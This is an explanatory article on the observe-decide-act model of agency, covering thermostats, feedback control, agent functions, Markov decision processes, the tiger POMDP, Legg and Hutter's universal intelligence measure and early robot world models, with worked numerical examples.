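# The observe, decide, act loop: goals, state, environment and tools as a model of agency

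## What the loop is

The observe, decide, act loop is a model of how a system pursues a goal over time. The system takes in information about its surroundings, selects an action and carries it out, then observes its surroundings again, which the action may have changed. It repeats these steps until it reaches the goal, or for as long as it runs. Control engineers, psychologists, economists and computer scientists all use some version of the model. People now also usually use it to describe software in which a language model does a task by editing files, running programs and reading the results.

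In artificial intelligence, the *agent* is the part that receives information and selects actions. The *environment* is everything outside the agent that its actions can affect or that can affect the information it receives.

### A thermostat, step by step

A household thermostat is simple enough to follow completely. Suppose it turns the heating on below 19.5 °C, turns it off above 20.5 °C, and leaves it as it is in between. Each step lasts ten minutes. The room loses 0.3 degrees per step, and the heating, when it is on, adds 0.9. The room starts at 19.4 degrees with the heating off.

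| Step | Temperature observed | Heating so far | Action | Temperature ten minutes later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.4 | off | on | 20.0 |
| 2 | 20.0 | on | on | 20.6 |
| 3 | 20.6 | on | off | 20.3 |
| 4 | 20.3 | off | off | 20.0 |
| 5 | 20.0 | off | off | 19.7 |
| 6 | 19.7 | off | off | 19.4 |
| 7 | 19.4 | off | on | 20.0 |

Step 7 is step 1 over again, so the room goes round once an hour between 19.4 and 20.6 degrees.

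The thermostat is the agent, and the room, the heater, the walls and the weather make up the environment. At each step the thermostat receives a single temperature, its *observation*, and sends out "on" or "off", its *action*. The *environment state* is the full condition of the environment at a moment. It includes far more than the observation, such as the heat stored in the walls, the temperature in every corner, and whether someone has left a window open. Franklin, Powell and Emami-Naeini, in *An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control*, give the example of a thermostat that hangs in the living room near a roaring fire while the person working in the study is cold.

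The observation is 20.0 in both steps 2 and 5, yet the action is "on" in one and "off" in the other, so the current reading alone does not determine the action. The thermostat must also retain one bit from earlier steps, which records whether the heating is on. What an agent retains and uses to choose its next action is its *agent state*. Poole and Mackworth (2023), in *Agent Design Space*, describe the thermostat this way, with two internal states (off and heating), three room conditions (cold, comfortable and hot), and the rule that a comfortable room leaves the internal state unchanged. The thermostat's *policy* is the full rule that gives an action for each combination of reading and retained bit.

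The *goal* is the standard by which outcomes count as better or worse, here a room close to 20 degrees. The device has two thresholds that a person chose, but nothing inside it represents a comfortable room.

A *stop condition* is a test that ends the loop, and the thermostat has none. Poole and Mackworth distinguish an achievement goal, which has to be true in some final state, from a maintenance goal, which has to be true in every state along the way. A robot that brings Sam a coffee has an achievement goal and can stop once Sam has the coffee. Heating a house is a maintenance goal, as is keeping a legged robot upright, since the robot would fall over if it stopped balancing. The test-operate-test-exit unit, which psychologists proposed in 1960, includes a stop condition.

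### Feedback, and what happens without it

The heater warms the room, and the room's temperature switches the heater on and off. Åström and Murray (2006) use the word *feedback* when two or more changing systems influence each other in this way. They warn that reasoning from cause to effect becomes circular here, so one has to analyze the system as a whole. Engineers call the loop *closed* when the connections form a cycle and *open* when something breaks that cycle. An agent in a closed loop can use new observations to change its later actions, while an agent in an open loop carries out a sequence of actions without them.

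A timer that heats for two steps and rests for four is an open-loop alternative to the thermostat, and it reproduces the table above exactly. If someone opens a window, the room loses 0.6 degrees per step instead of 0.3. The thermostat still keeps the room between 19.4 and 20.6 degrees, because the heating now comes on for four steps in every six. The timer keeps the same schedule, so the room ends each hour 1.8 degrees colder than it began. (A real room would cool more slowly as it approached the temperature outdoors.) The thermostat works without any information about windows because the window's effect on the room shows up in the temperature reading.

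Franklin and colleagues work out the same comparison for a car's cruise control. In their simplified car, one degree of throttle is worth 10 mph and each percent of uphill grade costs 5 mph, so that with throttle angle $u$ and grade $w$ the speed is $y = 10u - 5w$. An open-loop controller sets the throttle to a tenth of the desired speed $r$ and ignores the speedometer. The result is $y = r - 5w$, and at a desired 65 mph a 1% hill brings the car down to 60. A closed-loop controller sets the throttle to ten times the gap between desired and measured speed, $u = 10(r - y)$. Putting that into the first equation and solving for the speed gives

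$$y = \frac{100}{101}\,r - \frac{5}{101}\,w.$$

The same hill now slows the car by about 0.05 mph. A small drawback is that the car goes 64.4 mph instead of 65 on a level road. This type of controller acts only on the error, so some error has to remain for it to act on.

A larger multiplier would shrink both errors, but one that is too large makes a system unstable, as when a public-address amplifier starts to squeal. Åström and Murray add that feedback lets sensor noise into the system. They also point out that heaters and sensors lag, so a good thermostat turns the heating off a little before the room reaches the set temperature.

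Animals can run open loops too. In *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their textbook on artificial intelligence, Russell and Norvig describe a dung beetle that fetches a ball of dung to plug its nest. If someone takes the ball away on the way, the beetle still goes through the motions of plugging the nest. They also describe a sphex wasp that drags a caterpillar to its burrow and goes inside to check the burrow before pulling the caterpillar in. If an entomologist moves the caterpillar a few inches during the check, the wasp drags it back and checks again, and will do so dozens of times. Russell and Norvig present both as failures to learn, but only the beetle's loop is open. The wasp's loop is closed because it responds to where the caterpillar is, though its policy never changes.

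In current software, the closed loop separates agents from other uses of a language model. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a goal-directed closed loop and excludes single model calls and fixed scripts that do not revise their behavior as observations change. Someone who asks a model for a program and pastes in the answer has run an open loop. A coding agent is a language model inside a *harness*, the software that assembles the model's input, carries out the actions the model selects and returns the results. The agent writes the program, runs the tests, reads the error message and edits the program. If it stops when the tests pass, it has a stop condition, which the thermostat lacks.

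### The agent function and the agent program

Russell and Norvig define an agent very broadly, as anything that "can be viewed" as sensing its surroundings through sensors and acting on them through actuators. A sensor brings information in, as a camera or keyboard does, and an actuator carries actions out, as a motor or screen does. The words "can be viewed" matter because Russell and Norvig offer the notion as a tool for analyzing systems. They concede that one could view a pocket calculator as an agent whose action is to display "4", though this would hardly help anyone understand calculators. A thermostat is also an agent by this definition. Whether it is one in any stronger sense is an old dispute, which goes back at least to a 1943 paper by Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow that tied purpose to feedback.

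They then distinguish the *agent function* from the *agent program*. The agent function maps every possible sequence of observations to an action. It describes the agent's behavior from outside, without specifying how the agent produces it. The agent program is the code that runs on a machine and produces this behavior.

Many different programs can implement the same agent function. For example, a thermostat could store every reading since installation and, at each step, search backward for the most recent one outside the band from 19.5 to 20.5 degrees. If that reading was too cold, it turns the heating on. If the reading was too warm, or if there is no such reading, it turns the heating off. This design is wasteful, but it gives the same action as the one-bit thermostat for every possible series of readings.

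The distinction matters because nobody could build most agent functions by writing them down. Russell and Norvig consider a program that looks up each action in a table with a row for every possible sequence of observations. For chess, the table would need at least $10^{150}$ rows. For an hour of driving with a single camera, it would need more than $10^{250{,}000{,}000{,}000}$, while the observable universe has fewer than $10^{80}$ atoms. The lookup program would behave perfectly if it could exist, so building an agent means finding a small program that chooses the same actions as the table would. Russell and Norvig compare this to the five lines of calculator code that replaced printed tables of square roots.

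A program is also more restricted than the function because, as Poole and Mackworth point out in *Agents and Environments*, an agent has no direct access to its history. It has only the current observation and whatever it has stored.

How much an agent must store can depend on how one describes it. Russell and Norvig's exercises for *Intelligent Agents* include a thermostat with a wider band, three degrees either side of the setting. Students must decide whether it is a simple reflex agent, meaning one that acts on the current observation alone. If its possible actions are "switch on", "switch off" and "do nothing", it is, because the heater stays as the last command left it and the thermostat need not remember anything. If it has to send "on" or "off" at every step, as in the run above, it needs one bit to remember whether the heater is on. The hardware can be the same in both cases, with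 the memory counted as part of the environment in the first and part of the agent in the second.

### Describing a task

Russell and Norvig recommend writing down four things about a task before designing an agent for it: the performance measure, the environment, the actuators and the sensors. The performance measure is the external standard of success. They insist on defining it over states of the environment, because an agent that judged its own success could get a perfect score by deluding itself. Franklin and colleagues retell a factory story that illustrates the problem. A new worker at a nitroglycerin plant had orders to keep a temperature reading below 300 degrees, and his supervisor found him holding the thermometer under the cold tap while the batch overheated.

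In the table below, the description of the taxi and the ratings of chess and driving follow Russell and Norvig. The other entries apply their definitions to the thermostat and the coding agent.

| | Thermostat | Chess program | Driverless taxi | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance measure | Room near 20 °C, little fuel used | Win, or failing that draw | Safe, fast, legal and comfortable trips; profit | The change works and is what the user wanted |
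| Environment | Room, heater, weather, residents | Board, clock, opponent | Roads, traffic, pedestrians, customers | Code files, operating system, tests, user |
| Actuators | Heater switch | Moves | Steering, accelerator, brake, horn, display | Calls that edit files and run commands |
| Sensors | Thermometer | Board position, clock | Cameras, speedometer, GPS, passenger's keyboard | File contents, program output, user's messages |
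| Observable? | Partly | Fully | Partly | Partly |
| Deterministic? | No | Yes | No | Mostly |
| While the agent computes | Room changes slowly | Board waits, clock runs | Traffic moves | Files mostly wait |
| Other agents? | Usually ignored | One opponent | Many | User, sometimes other programmers |

An environment is *fully observable* if the agent's sensors give access to its complete state at each moment. Russell and Norvig also accept a looser definition, in which the sensors need only detect everything relevant to the choice of action. A coding agent's environment doesn't meet even the looser definition, because the agent reads only a few files at a time and what the user wants may not be in any of them. Poole and Mackworth suspect that this kind of uncertainty complicates an agent's reasoning more than anything else.

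An environment is *deterministic* if its current state and the agent's action together fix the next state. Chess counts as deterministic even though the program cannot predict its opponent's reply, because Russell and Norvig's definition ignores uncertainty that comes only from other agents' choices. Poole and Mackworth give the example of a computer's file system, where a program can predict the result of deleting a file. Much of a coding agent's environment is also predictable, but downloads sometimes fail, and some tests pass on one run and fail on the next.

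Driving and chess differ most in the row about computing time. In a *dynamic* environment, one that changes while the agent deliberates, not having decided yet amounts to deciding to do nothing. A taxi keeps moving while it computes its next action. In chess, the pieces stay put while the player thinks, and only the player's remaining time runs down.

Russell and Norvig propose treating an object as another agent, instead of a piece of physics, when its behavior is best described as maximizing a performance measure that depends on what the first agent does. A chess opponent passes this test, but a blowing leaf does not. The table's entry for the thermostat is less certain. A resident who turns up the dial because the room feels cold probably passes, yet designers usually treat residents as a disturbance, like the wind. Russell and Norvig acknowledge that their own ratings are similarly loose.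 They list medical diagnosis as a task without other agents, but then mention uncooperative patients and skeptical staff.

These properties are separate from whether the agent, or its designer, knows the environment's rules. A solitaire player can know every rule and still not see the face-down cards. A new video game may show its whole state on the screen to a player who doesn't know what the buttons do. Driving is hard in nearly every respect except that its rules are known. When Russell and Norvig wrote the chapter, they described a fully automated taxi as somewhat beyond existing technology, but such taxis now carry passengers in several cities.

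### One model under many names

A psychologist would describe these loops as an organism receiving stimuli from its environment and sending responses to it. In control theory, a controller receives the state and sends control signals to a "plant". Sutton (2022), in *The Quest for a Common Model of the Intelligent Decision Maker*, argues that psychology, artificial intelligence, economics, control theory and neuroscience already share most of one model, but that their different terms make this hard to see.

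In Sutton's model, an agent and a world exchange actions and observations. The agent's goal is to maximize its total *reward*, a number it receives at each step. The agent has four components, connected by what Sutton calls the subjective state, which is another name for the agent state.

*Perception* turns the stream of observations and actions into that state. It should compute each new state from the previous state, the latest observation and the latest action, without going back over the whole history. The *reactive policy* maps the state to an action, and has to be fast. The *value function* estimates how much reward will follow from the present state, quickly and without an explanation, rather like an intuition. The *transition model* predicts which state would come next if the agent took a given action. The agent can use it to try out actions without performing them, evaluate the predicted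 states with the value function, and adjust its policy. Sutton is willing to call this planning or even reason. He avoids the more common name "world model" because he thinks much of an agent's model of the world is in perception.

The thermostat has rudimentary forms of the first two components and lacks the other two. Sutton says that agents with all four fully developed are rare, so this is no objection to the model. He included only what the fields have in common and left out anything specific to our world, such as vision, language, three-dimensional space and other agents.

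Sutton expects a common vocabulary to help ideas and results pass more easily between disciplines. This happened when neuroscientists came to interpret bursts of dopamine in the brain as errors in predicted reward, a concept used in reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which agents learn from reward. Researchers could also explain a new design by how it differs from the common model. There might one day be a science of decision making that belongs to neither biology nor engineering, which he thinks would be worth having for its own sake.

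Sutton's evidence is a brief survey of the terms each discipline uses, and they match less well than the model suggests. He lists "utility" as another name for reward and then as the economists' name for the value function, although in his model reward is what arrives now and value is a forecast of future reward. The controller's "state" corresponds to what Sutton calls the observation, which is harmless when the sensors reveal everything but quite harmful otherwise. These mismatches could be a reason to doubt that the fields share a model, or the best argument for agreeing on terms. Sutton also concedes that his model leaves out exploration, curiosity, and the subtasks an agent sets for itself. He considers the subtasks important but omitted them because too few of his colleagues agree.

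## Observations, state and policies in mathematical form

The mathematics of the loop can start from two finite sets, the actions $\mathcal{A}$ and the observations $\mathcal{O}$. Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, call this pair an *interface*. Each set needs at least two members, because a channel that always carries the same symbol carries no information. For the thermostat, the actions are "on" and "off", and the observations are the temperatures its thermometer can show. The *history* is the sequence of all observations and actions so far, such as 19.4, on, 20.0, on, 20.6.

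An agent is then a function that takes any history ending in an observation and gives a probability for each action. An environment is a function that takes any history ending in an action and gives a probability for each observation. In symbols,

$$\lambda : \mathcal{H}_{\ldots\mathcal{O}} \to \Delta(\mathcal{A}), \qquad e : \mathcal{H}_{\ldots\mathcal{A}} \to \Delta(\mathcal{O}),$$

where $\lambda$ is the agent, $e$ is the environment, $\mathcal{H}$ stands for the histories, and $\Delta$ for the possible assignments of probability.

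This is Russell and Norvig's agent function with chance added. It is also a complete policy, so at this level an agent and its policy are the same thing. Legg and Hutter (2007) use nearly the same setup in *Universal Intelligence* and mention that the agent could even be a program that outputs the digits of $\sqrt{e}$ or a person pressing buttons on a keyboard.

### Swapping the agent and the environment

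The two functions have the same form. Abel and colleagues note that swapping the two sets turns every agent into an environment and every environment into an agent. The definitions therefore also allow us to describe the room as an agent whose observations are "on" and "off" and whose actions are temperatures. Under this description, the room switches the thermostat off by sending it 20.6.

The symmetry between agent and environment suits games such as poker. When Alice and Bob play, each receives the other's bets as observations, so each is the other's environment. Abel and colleagues use this example to explain two quantities, both measured as amounts of information. An agent's *empowerment* is how much its actions can influence its later observations, and its *plasticity* is how much its observations can influence its later actions. They prove that Alice's plasticity equals Bob's empowerment,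 and vice versa.

Abel and colleagues also speculate that a system is an agent if and only if it has some plasticity and some empowerment. By their own theorem, the room meets this condition whenever the thermostat does, so the condition cannot distinguish between them. Also, in an environment without randomness, every agent has zero plasticity because its past actions already determine what it observes. The room in the thermostat table was such an environment, so its thermostat would not count as an agent unless someone opened windows at random. They concede that this looks puzzling and suggest a variant that measures how observations influence the agent's memory or beliefs.

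The bare formalism mainly lacks a goal. Legg and Hutter supply one by attaching a reward to each observation. This breaks the symmetry between agent and environment, because only the agent receives rewards. Whether a reward can express every goal is a separate question. In Legg and Hutter's Two Coins Game, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, sees the result, and wins a dollar if the guess was right. With fair coins, always guessing one head earns 50 cents a round on average, twice as much as always guessing zero or always guessing two. If the coins are biased, a player who keeps count of past results could notice and change the guess.

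The formalism also assumes that the world is already divided into agent and environment, although a real robot is part of the world it acts on. Biehl (2018), in *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, finds this assumption too restrictive for a general account, which would have to identify the agents in a world whose laws are the same everywhere.

### When a state can replace the history

A policy that lists an action for every history has the same problem as Russell and Norvig's lookup table, which would be far too large to build. A *state* is a summary that can stand in for the history. It has the *Markov property* if, given the current state and action, the rest of the history makes no difference to the probabilities of the next state and reward:

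$$\Pr(S_{t+1}, R_{t+1} \mid S_t, A_t) = \Pr(S_{t+1}, R_{t+1} \mid S_0, A_0, R_1, \ldots, S_t, A_t).$$

In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their reinforcement learning textbook, Sutton and Barto advise reading the Markov property as a restriction on the state rather than on the process. If the past still helps predict what happens next once the state is known, the designer has left something out of the state.

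In the simplified room of the thermostat table, the next temperature depends only on the current temperature and the current command, so the temperature is a Markov state for predicting the room. The thermostat also stores one bit, but only to prevent constant switching. If every switch carried a small penalty, the reward would depend on the previous command too, so the state would have to include it. In a real room, the temperature would not be enough even for prediction. The walls store heat, so a room with warm walls cools more slowly than a room with cold walls and the same reading.

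A photograph of a chessboard shows where every piece stands, but not whose turn it is or which earlier moves affect what is now legal. Under the laws of the international chess federation, FIDE (2022), players lose the right to castle (a joint move of the king and a rook) once their king has moved, and they cannot castle with a rook that has moved. If a king moves away and back, the photograph looks the same as before, but that player can never castle. A pawn may also capture an enemy pawn *en passant*, as if that pawn had advanced one square instead of two, but only on the next move after the advance.

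A player can claim a draw when the same position occurs for the third time, so the state has to include positions from further back. It needs only those since the last capture or pawn move, because earlier ones cannot recur.

Even "the same position" needs a careful definition. *Three-fold repetition and en-passant*, a Chess.com discussion, includes a game in which the same arrangement of pieces occurs three times with White to move. Each time, White cannot castle immediately because Black's queen attacks a square that White's king would have to cross. But before the third occurrence, White's rook has moved away and come back. White's available moves are the same each time, and one participant thought that the rule as written allowed a draw claim. Another replied that the possible moves also include those on later turns.

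The Markov property supports the second view. If the queen later leaves, White could castle after the first two occurrences but not after the third, so the positions have different futures. The federation's rule also counts two positions as different if a player has lost a castling right between them.

A full chess state contains the arrangement of the pieces, the player to move, up to four castling rights, any pawn open to capture en passant, and a record of earlier positions. Chess is fully observable for a player who has followed the game from the start, but not for someone who arrives halfway through and sees only the board.

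### Decision processes and the Bellman equation

A *Markov decision process* is a task in which the agent always observes a state with the Markov property. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) defines it by a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function and a reward function. The transition function $T(s, a, s')$ gives the probability of reaching state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. The reward function $R(s, a)$ gives the average immediate reward for taking that action in that state. In such a task, a policy needs only one action for each state, instead of one for each history.

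Sutton and Barto give a small example, a robot that collects empty soda cans in an office. The state is its battery level, which is either high or low. The robot can search for cans or wait for someone to bring one, and when the battery is low it can also go back to its base to recharge.

Their chapter leaves most of the quantities as symbols, so suppose each can earns a reward of 1, a period of searching yields two cans on average, and a period of waiting yields one. Searching on a high battery leaves it low half the time. Searching on a low battery runs it flat half the time, and then someone has to rescue and recharge the robot, which gives a reward of −3.

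The quantity to maximize is the *return*, the total of all rewards from now on, usually with later rewards counting for less:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \cdots$$

The *discount factor* $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and keeps the sum finite when the task has no end. Kaelbling and colleagues also interpret it as the probability that a run continues after each step. If runs ended this way, the expected total without discounting would equal the original expected discounted return. With $\gamma = 0.9$, such a run would last ten steps on average.

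The *value* of a state under a policy is the return to expect from that state onward. The best value that any policy can achieve, written $V^*$, satisfies the *Bellman equation*:

$$V^*(s) = \max_a \Big[ R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\,V^*(s') \Big].$$

In words, a state is worth as much as the best action available in it. An action is worth what it pays immediately, plus the discounted average value of the states it may lead to. The equation looks circular because $V^*$ appears on both sides, but it is really a set of simultaneous equations, one for each state, with exactly one solution. For the robot with $\gamma = 0.9$, writing $H$ and $L$ for the values of a high and a low battery, the equations are

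$$H = \max\{\,2 + 0.9(\tfrac12 H + \tfrac12 L),\;\; 1 + 0.9H\,\}$$

$$L = \max\{\,-0.5 + 0.9(\tfrac12 L + \tfrac12 H),\;\; 1 + 0.9L,\;\; 0.9H\,\}.$$

The options in each line are searching, waiting and, when the battery is low, recharging. The solution is $H \approx 13.8$ and $L \approx 12.4$. The best policy is to search when the battery is high and recharge when it is low. Waiting on a low battery would be worth about 12.2, only slightly less than recharging.

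With $\gamma = 0.5$, the best policy changes, so the choice of discount factor partly determines what the robot should do. The robot collects no cans during the period it spends recharging, and the extra cans it collects later come too late to make up for this. A robot with a low battery therefore does best to sit and wait for cans forever.

A computer can solve the equations by *value iteration*. It starts with a value of zero for every state, puts these values into the right-hand side to get new ones, and repeats this until they almost stop changing. Each round accounts for one more remaining step. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the robot's values for high and low are 2 and 1 after one round, 3.35 and 1.90 after two, and 4.36 and 3.02 after three. A robot on a low battery should wait if it has one or two steps left, but recharge if it has three. The best policy for a task with a deadline can therefore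 depend on the time remaining. In an endless discounted task, the future always has the same expected length, so one fixed policy is best.

### When the agent cannot see the state

Kaelbling and colleagues focus mainly on tasks where the agent doesn't know the state, which they call *partially observable* Markov decision processes. Their opening example is a robot in an office building that sometimes overshoots when it moves and sometimes mistakes a corridor for a corner. If it acted on its latest observation alone, it would do the same thing in every place that looked alike. Some randomness in its choices would help it escape endless loops, but memory would help more.

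The formal definition adds a set of observations and an observation function $O(s', a, o)$, the probability of observing $o$ after action $a$ has led to state $s'$. The agent keeps a *belief state* $b$, which assigns a probability to each state. After each action and observation it computes a new one by Bayes' rule:

$$b'(s') = \frac{O(s',a,o)\,\sum_s T(s,a,s')\,b(s)}{\Pr(o \mid a, b)}.$$

The sum shifts the probabilities to the states the action may have led to. The factor in front of the sum gives more weight to states in which the actual observation was likely. The denominator makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

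To illustrate this, Kaelbling and colleagues use a row of four squares. The third is the goal, and the other three look identical. A robot that tries to move east succeeds 90% of the time and otherwise moves west. If it runs into the end of the row, it stays where it is. It starts on one of the three non-goal squares, each with probability one third.

If the robot moves east and doesn't see the goal, its beliefs for the four squares become 0.10, 0.45, 0 and 0.45. If the same thing happens again, they become 0.10, 0.16, 0 and 0.74. The robot can then be fairly confident that it is at the eastern end, even though all the squares it has seen look the same.

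### The tiger problem

The best-known example in their paper has two states. An agent faces two closed doors, with a tiger behind one and a prize behind the other. Opening the prize door gives a reward of 10, and opening the tiger's door gives a reward of −100. The agent can also listen, which gives a reward of −1 and correctly identifies the tiger's door 85% of the time. Once the agent opens a door, the game restarts with the tiger behind a random door.

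At the start, the tiger is equally likely to be on either side, and opening a door is worth $(10 - 100)/2 = -45$ on average. Suppose the agent listens and hears the tiger on the left. The probability of "left" is now 0.85, and opening the door on the right is worth

$$0.85 \times 10 - 0.15 \times 100 = -6.5.$$

That is still worse than paying 1 to listen again. If the second report also points to the left, the probability becomes

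$$\frac{0.85 \times 0.85}{0.85 \times 0.85 + 0.15 \times 0.15} = \frac{0.7225}{0.745} \approx 0.97,$$

and opening the door on the right is worth about 6.7. A third agreeing report would raise this to 9.4.

The most likely state is "left" after one report and after two, but the best action is different in the two cases. An agent that remembered only its best guess about the state would play badly, because the best action also depends on how uncertain that guess is.

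If the second report contradicts the first, the probability goes back to exactly 0.5. Each report multiplies or divides the odds by the same factor, $0.85/0.15 \approx 5.7$, so the probability depends only on one side's lead in reports over the other, not on the order or total number of reports. For the endless, discounted version of the game, Kaelbling and colleagues computed the best policy, which is to listen until one side leads by two reports and then open the other door. An agent can follow this policy by tracking the lead with a counter, without calculating any probabilities.

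The agent stops at a lead of two because the game continues after each door. With this rule, it listens about 2.7 times per door, opens the safe one 97% of the time and earns a net reward of about 4.0 per door. Waiting for a lead of three would raise the net reward to about 5.2 per door, but each door would take 5.2 steps instead of 3.7, so the agent would earn slightly less per step (0.98 instead of 1.08). If the game ended after the first door and there were no discounting, a lead of three would be best.

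The agent needs more memory when its hearing is poorer. When listening is only 65% accurate, the best policy is to open a door only after one side has five more reports than the other. This takes about 15 listens per door, and the penalties for listening add up to more than the prize, but the agent cannot leave the game.

With exactly two steps left before a deadline, the best policy never opens a door. Opening one would move the tiger, so the agent would have no idea where it was and would have to use its last step to listen. It does better to listen first and decide on the last step.

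Listening and opening a door are in the same set of actions. Kaelbling and colleagues consider it important that the model does not distinguish between acting to learn something and acting to change something, because most actions do both. For example, a robot that stops to ask for directions also arrives later, and a robot that crashes into a wall also learns that the corridor is a dead end.

### Why the belief is enough, and what it costs

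In the tiger problem a single number replaces the whole history, and in any task of this kind the agent's belief can do the same. Future observations depend on the present state and the agent's future actions. Since the agent doesn't know the state, it averages over the possible states, using its beliefs as weights. Two histories that lead to the same belief therefore give the same probabilities for everything that can happen next, and the same plan is best after both. Statisticians call such a summary a *sufficient statistic*. The belief has the Markov property even though the observation does not, so a partially observable task becomes an ordinary decision process whose states are beliefs.

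The reward in this new process is the average reward under the agent's belief. Kaelbling and colleagues admit that the agent therefore seems to earn rewards merely for believing that it is in a good state. They answer that the agent's beliefs are accurate because it computes them from a correct model of the world.

That is a strong assumption. If the agent in the tiger problem wrongly assumed its hearing was 99% accurate, it would expect to gain 8.9 by opening a door after one report, but would lose 6.5 on average. Many working systems don't compute a belief. The agent state of a language model agent, for instance, is mostly the text in its *context window*, the limited amount of text the model can take into account at once.

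Exact solutions also take a lot of computation. Even with two states there are infinitely many possible beliefs, so a program can't go through them one by one. Kaelbling and colleagues instead work with *policy trees*. A policy tree is a complete conditional plan that gives a first action, then a second action for each possible observation, and so on. The tiger problem has 3 one-step trees, 27 two-step trees, 2,187 three-step trees, and more than 14 million four-step trees.

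Most of these trees are useless, and a program can identify them. In the tiger problem, the value of each tree is a straight line when plotted against the probability that the tiger is on the left. The upper edge of all the lines gives the best achievable value at each probability, so a tree whose line never reaches that edge is never the best choice. With one step left, all three actions reach the upper edge, though opening a door beats listening only when the agent is at least 90% sure where the tiger is. With two steps left, only 5 of the 27 trees reach the upper edge.

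Discarding the useless trees helps a great deal, but in bad cases the number of useful ones still grows exponentially. Kaelbling and colleagues present the *witness algorithm* as faster in practice than earlier methods, but it became impractical beyond about 15 states and 15 observations. With an approximate method, they found a very good solution for a hallway with 89 states. They also note that some endless tasks have no optimal policy with a finite number of memory states, because the agent would have to count without limit. Faster computers have raised these numbers since 1998, but a driverless taxi or a coding agent faces far more states than any exact method can handle.

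### Scoring an agent across all environments

All the values so far describe how well a policy does in one particular environment. Legg and Hutter wanted a single score for how well an agent does in general, which they propose as a definition of intelligence. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, played superbly, but a small change in the rules of chess would have made it useless without help from its engineers, whereas Garry Kasparov would still have been a formidable opponent. Their score for an agent $\pi$ adds up its values in all environments:

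$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}.$$

Here $E$ contains every environment, including those that involve chance, that a computer could simulate and whose total reward can never exceed 1. This limit replaces the discount factor, which Legg and Hutter wanted to avoid. An agent with $\gamma = 0.95$ has an effective horizon of about 20 steps, and for any such horizon, some task needs a longer one. $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the agent's expected total reward in environment $\mu$.

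The weight $2^{-K(\mu)}$ makes simple environments count for more. $K(\mu)$ is the *Kolmogorov complexity* of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it, so each additional bit halves the weight. Legg and Hutter justify this by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence.

In one thought experiment, someone lays out twenty $10 notes and asks you about each in turn, "Yes or no?" You get the note if you say yes. After twelve rounds, any intelligent person would say yes again, but the thirteenth yes gets you shot. Saying yes was still the intelligent choice, so a measure of intelligence should reward habits that work in most simple environments, even if they fail in a few strange ones.

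The resulting rankings are mostly reasonable. An agent that acts at random scores very low. Deep Blue does too, because chess is only one of many environments and has a small weight. A crude learner that records which action has brought the most reward after each observation scores higher than Deep Blue. It fails in an environment that rewards the agent only when its action differs from its previous one, because it doesn't remember its previous action. A learner that remembers one step further back can succeed there.

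The theoretical agent *AIXI* has the highest score. It considers every environment in $E$ that fits its history, weights each by its simplicity, and picks the action with the highest expected total reward. No computer can run AIXI or calculate the score exactly, because no program can work out $K$ in every case. Legg and Hutter accept this because they are offering a definition, not a practical test.

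*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects that the score is biased toward simple environments. Almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet the score depends almost entirely on those at or below 100. Legg and Hutter intended something like this, but it makes the score depend heavily on which environments count as simple.

That in turn depends on the *reference machine*, the idealized computer used to measure program length. A program that is short on one machine may be long on another. This hardly matters when the aim is only to measure complexity, because any such machine can run another's programs through a translator that adds a fixed number of bits. But in the score those bits are an exponent, so ten extra bits divide an environment's weight by about a thousand.

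Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that for any policy a computer can carry out, including "do nothing", there is a reference machine that puts its score arbitrarily close to the maximum. Their construction gives most of the weight to an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows the chosen policy, and gives no reward after the first deviation. An AIXI built on this machine follows the policy too, unless it expects almost no reward from doing so. If the policy is terrible, this AIXI scores close to the minimum on the original machine. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI's intelligence is relative to the choice of machine.

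Allowing only machines with short translators to and from some standard machine would not reliably exclude these contrived machines, because their translators can be quite short. If AIXI is to stick to the chosen policy whenever its expected reward exceeds a thousandth of the maximum, then by Leike and Hutter's calculation the contrived machine needs only ten extra bits to run the standard machine's programs. The translator in the other direction has to include a description of the policy, which is also short for "do nothing". Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), adds that any such restriction just moves the problem to the choice of the standard machine.

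Pure prediction doesn't have this problem. A program that uses a strange reference machine to predict a sequence bit by bit makes a limited number of extra mistakes and then recovers, because it sees the correct bit whatever it predicted. An agent sees only the results of the actions it takes. AIXI with the contrived reference machine expects endless punishment for deviating from the policy, so it never deviates and never learns that there is no punishment.

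## Does an agent need a model of its world?

The agent in the tiger problem could compute its beliefs only because it already knew how reliable its hearing was and what opening each door would do. Such knowledge is a *world model*, which an agent uses to predict how the environment will respond to actions. Some agents, such as thermostats, work without a world model, so the dispute is about how much an agent can do without one.

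### Shakey, and robots without a map

Between 1966 and 1972, the Stanford Research Institute built Shakey, a wheeled robot with a television camera, a range finder and bump sensors. It worked in specially prepared rooms with large painted blocks. Someone typed in a goal, such as pushing a certain block into a certain room. Shakey's programs turned its sensor readings into a list of logical statements about where the robot and the blocks were and which doors joined which rooms.

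The planning program STRIPS also had a description of every action. To push a block, for example, the robot had to be next to it, and after the push the block would be in the new place and no longer in the old one. STRIPS searched for a sequence of actions that would turn the current list of statements into one that included the goal. The action descriptions were a world model because they let the program work out the effect of a push without the robot pushing anything.

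Shakey checked its progress and could plan again if an action failed. But it was slow, and its plans depended on the list being accurate. If someone moved a block while the robot was looking elsewhere, the next plan would start from a false statement.

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, argued in *Intelligence without representation* (1991) that the world is its own best model. A robot that can look again doesn't need to store a description that may be out of date. He built robots in layers, each connecting sensors directly to motors. In a robot called Allen, the lowest layer steered it away from nearby obstacles, the next made it wander, and a third sent it toward distant places it had detected. A higher layer could override a lower one, but the lower layers worked without it.

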